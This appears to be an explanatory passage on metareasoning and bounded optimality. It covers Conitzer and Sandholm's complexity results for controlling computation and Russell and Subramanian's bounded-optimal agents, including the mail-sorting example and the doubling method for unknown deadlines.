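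This problem is easy if every solver has diminishing returns, so that each hour on a city brings no more improvement than the hour before. Boddy and Dean had already found a fast method for that case. But many algorithms need time to set up before they improve anything, and some stop improving until they switch to another technique. The company then has to choose which set-ups to spend its time on, which is like choosing which items to pack in a bag that can't hold them all. Conitzer and Sandholm proved their result by showing that any such packing problem can be rewritten as a problem about dividing time. They noted that there may still be methods that are fast when the numbers are small. For example, a computer could easily try all 21 ways of dividing five whole hours among three cities.

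Uncertainty also makes it hard to choose which options to examine. For example, a robot can dig at one of three sites, or not dig and receive 1. Site A has gold worth 5 with probability 1/8, site B has silver worth 3 with probability 1/2, and site C has copper worth 2 with probability 1/2. The robot has five units of time for tests, which take two units at A, three at B and two at C. The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times out of 15.

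The robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold at A next, because a positive result would raise the expected value of digging there to 3.33, which is more than 3. Testing for copper would be pointless, because copper is worth less than silver. If there is no silver, the robot should test for copper instead, which gives it an even chance of getting 2 rather than 1. These possibilities are easy to compare with three sites, but with many the problem is NP-hard, even if the robot can test each site only once and every site turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

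The last decision is which questions to ask about a single unknown. A robot has reached a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Walking down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but either action in the wrong place destroys the robot. It should therefore walk away, for a value of 0, unless it is certain what the gap is. It can ask three questions:

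- *Am I inside a building?* "Yes" means that the gap is a staircase, while "no" leaves all three possibilities.
- *If I drop something, do I hear it land?* "Yes" rules out the canyon, and "no" rules out the staircase.
- *Can I walk around the gap?* "Yes" rules out the canyon, while "no" leaves all three possibilities.

If a question has two possible answers for a given kind of gap, each is equally likely. With time for only one question, the robot should ask whether it is inside, because neither of the other questions can make it certain. With time for two, it should begin by dropping something. If it hears the object land, it should then ask whether it is inside; otherwise, it should ask whether it can walk around the gap. This plan is worth 5/12 on average, while starting with either of the other questions is worth at most 1/3. A meta-level that used Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption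 would assign no value to dropping something.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing such questions is *PSPACE-hard*, which researchers believe to be harder still. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If each state of the world allows only one answer to each question, choosing the questions is still NP-hard.

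These results concern the worst case, so a method could still be fast on most problems, or always find a good choice quickly but not always the best one. Conitzer and Sandholm wrote that they did not intend the results as an argument against metareasoning, but the results are a strong argument against aiming for perfectly controlled search. They also help to explain why the successful controllers in earlier sections use shortcuts, such as looking one step ahead or learning a rule from examples.

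### Judging the whole program

If an agent can't always find the best action, or even the best way to look for it, it is not obvious what a good agent should achieve. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compared four possible standards:

- Under *perfect rationality*, the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived. This allows no time for computation, so no real agent can achieve it except in trivial surroundings.
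- Under *calculative rationality*, the agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it began to think. A chess program could meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long over a move.
- Under *metalevel rationality*, the agent carries out the best possible combination of computations and action for each decision. I. J. Good had proposed a version of this in 1971. It counts the cost of the computations but not the cost of choosing them, and choosing them may be harder than the original problem.
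- Under *bounded optimality*, the agent runs the best program for its machine and its surroundings.

For a machine *M* and a range of environments **E**, let *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) be the average utility that results when *M* runs the program *l*. The bounded-optimal program is:

> *l*\* = the program *l*, among all those that *M* can run, with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

The delivery robot shows the difference from metalevel rationality most clearly. Suppose the shortest route takes 20 minutes on half its trips and 12 minutes on the other half. The table gives the delivery times in minutes for four programs.

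| Program | 20-minute trip | 12-minute trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the rough planner | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Always uses the exact planner | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| Takes 10 seconds to choose the better planner | 24.2 | 15.2 | 19.7 |
| Takes two minutes to choose the better planner | 26 | 17 | 21.5 |

The last two programs always choose the better planner, so they would be equally good if judged only by that choice. Bounded optimality ranks the program that takes ten seconds as the best of the four and the one that takes two minutes as the worst. The regress does not arise, because a program's score already accounts for the time spent at every level. A second meta-level belongs in the program only if the whole program does better with it, and the best program may have no meta-level.

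### Bounded-optimal mail sorting

Russell and Subramanian found such programs for a simple class of agents. Their example is a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several procedures for reading the code, each with a known running time and quality, and slower ones are usually more accurate. A program is a fixed sequence of these procedures. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to sort the current one using the best result it has so far.

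If the machine knows when the next letter will arrive, it should run only the best procedure that will finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, it should run only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. A sequence of procedures is useful when the deadline is uncertain, because a quick procedure provides an answer in case the next letter comes early. Russell and Subramanian gave a dynamic programming method for finding the best sequence from the probabilities of different arrival times.

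A simulated sorter could choose among 40 neural networks. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better than the single network on the same machine. When the gaps between letters became less regular, the sequence's performance hardly changed, but its advantage grew. The result is modest, but there is a proof that no other sequence of those networks would do better under the same assumptions.

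### Doubling the time when the deadline is unknown

Strict bounded optimality depends on the exact machine, so a slightly faster processor could make a different program the best one. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. It resembles the usual way of comparing algorithms, which ignores constant factors in running time. A program *l* meets the standard if there is some constant *k* such that, in every sufficiently complex environment:

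> worst result of *l* on a machine *k* times faster ≥ worst result of any other program on the original machine

The program is basically sound and needs at most a faster machine to match competing programs. If the required speedup *k* were enormous, the standard would mean little.

This looser standard allows one program to handle deadlines that its designer does not know. The method, which Russell had developed with Zilberstein, is to prepare a good program for each of a series of known deadlines that double in length, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and run the programs one after another. When the real deadline arrives, the agent uses the best answer so far.

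Suppose the deadline comes after 5 seconds. A program designed for exactly that deadline can use all 5. To be sure of doing at least as well, the doubling program has to finish its 8-second part, since its 4-second part might do worse. By then it has used up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds of computation. A machine four times faster can do that in 3.75 seconds, so the answer is ready in time.

The same holds for any deadline *T* that is at least as long as the first one in the series. Each deadline is twice the one before, so the first one that is no shorter than *T* is less than 2*T*. The earlier deadlines add up to less than this one, so all the programs up to and including it take less than 2 × 2*T* = 4*T* in total. One factor of two comes from rounding the deadline up, and the other from the earlier attempts. The factor approaches four when the real deadline falls just after one in the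 series. With a deadline slightly over 4 seconds, for example, the program needs 15 seconds of computation.

An example from Russell and Subramanian shows the practical value of this guarantee. Three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds. A best sequence runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, for an average quality of 0.25. The doubling program runs the 2-second procedure twice, for the deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and then the 7-second one. On a machine four times faster, it has the best answer after 2.75 seconds and never has a worse answer than the other sequence running on the original machine. On the original machine, it would not finish the 7-second procedure in time and would average only 0.16. A designer who knows the probabilities should use the sequence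 made for them, and keep the doubling program for when they are unknown or likely to change.

The doubling program also needs a way to tell when to act. With a deadline, a signal such as the arrival of the next letter is enough. If each second of delay instead lowers the value of acting, no signal comes, and the program could compute for too long. Russell and Subramanian solve this by calculating a target quality from the cost of time and having the program act as soon as it reaches the target. That calculation needs information that the rest of the program doesn't need.

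### A target without a route

A natural objection to bounded optimality is that it sets a target without explaining how to reach it. Russell and Subramanian imagine a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory. Only a finite number of programs can fit in that memory, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. But the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits, so nobody could test them all. Finding the best program looks much harder than finding a good move, which is the problem the agent was supposed to solve. The designer also needs to know which environments the agent will face and how likely each one is.

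Russell and Subramanian can reply that the target is at least attainable, because some program is always the best one available for a real machine, even though none can be perfectly rational on it. Designers can also use the standard without finding that program, by running any two designs on the same machine and comparing them with all the resources each uses counted.

The mail sorter example also gives a partial method for designing a bounded agent. Russell and Subramanian proved that the sorter's designer can start with procedures learned from examples. If every learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best possible quality for its running time, and every quality estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting sequence of procedures is within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the best possible. The estimation error counts twice because it can make a poor sequence look better than it is and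 a good one look worse. Learning can guarantee this accuracy only with high probability, and the designer needs enough examples that resemble the letters the machine will sort.

This answers the objection for small, well-defined classes of programs. For broader classes, bounded optimality has so far been more useful for judging designs than for producing them. Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that their agents were very simple and that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve among more varied programs. If an agent keeps learning but its program is too small to hold everything useful, it may also have to keep rewriting that program and never settle on one best design.

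Training for many of the learned controllers in earlier sections searches for a good program within a narrow class, but the training score does not always account for the computation the controller itself uses. For Kherrour's controller, for example, the score did not penalize the time taken to run its neural network. A controller can therefore get the best score in training without being the best program for the machine that will run it.
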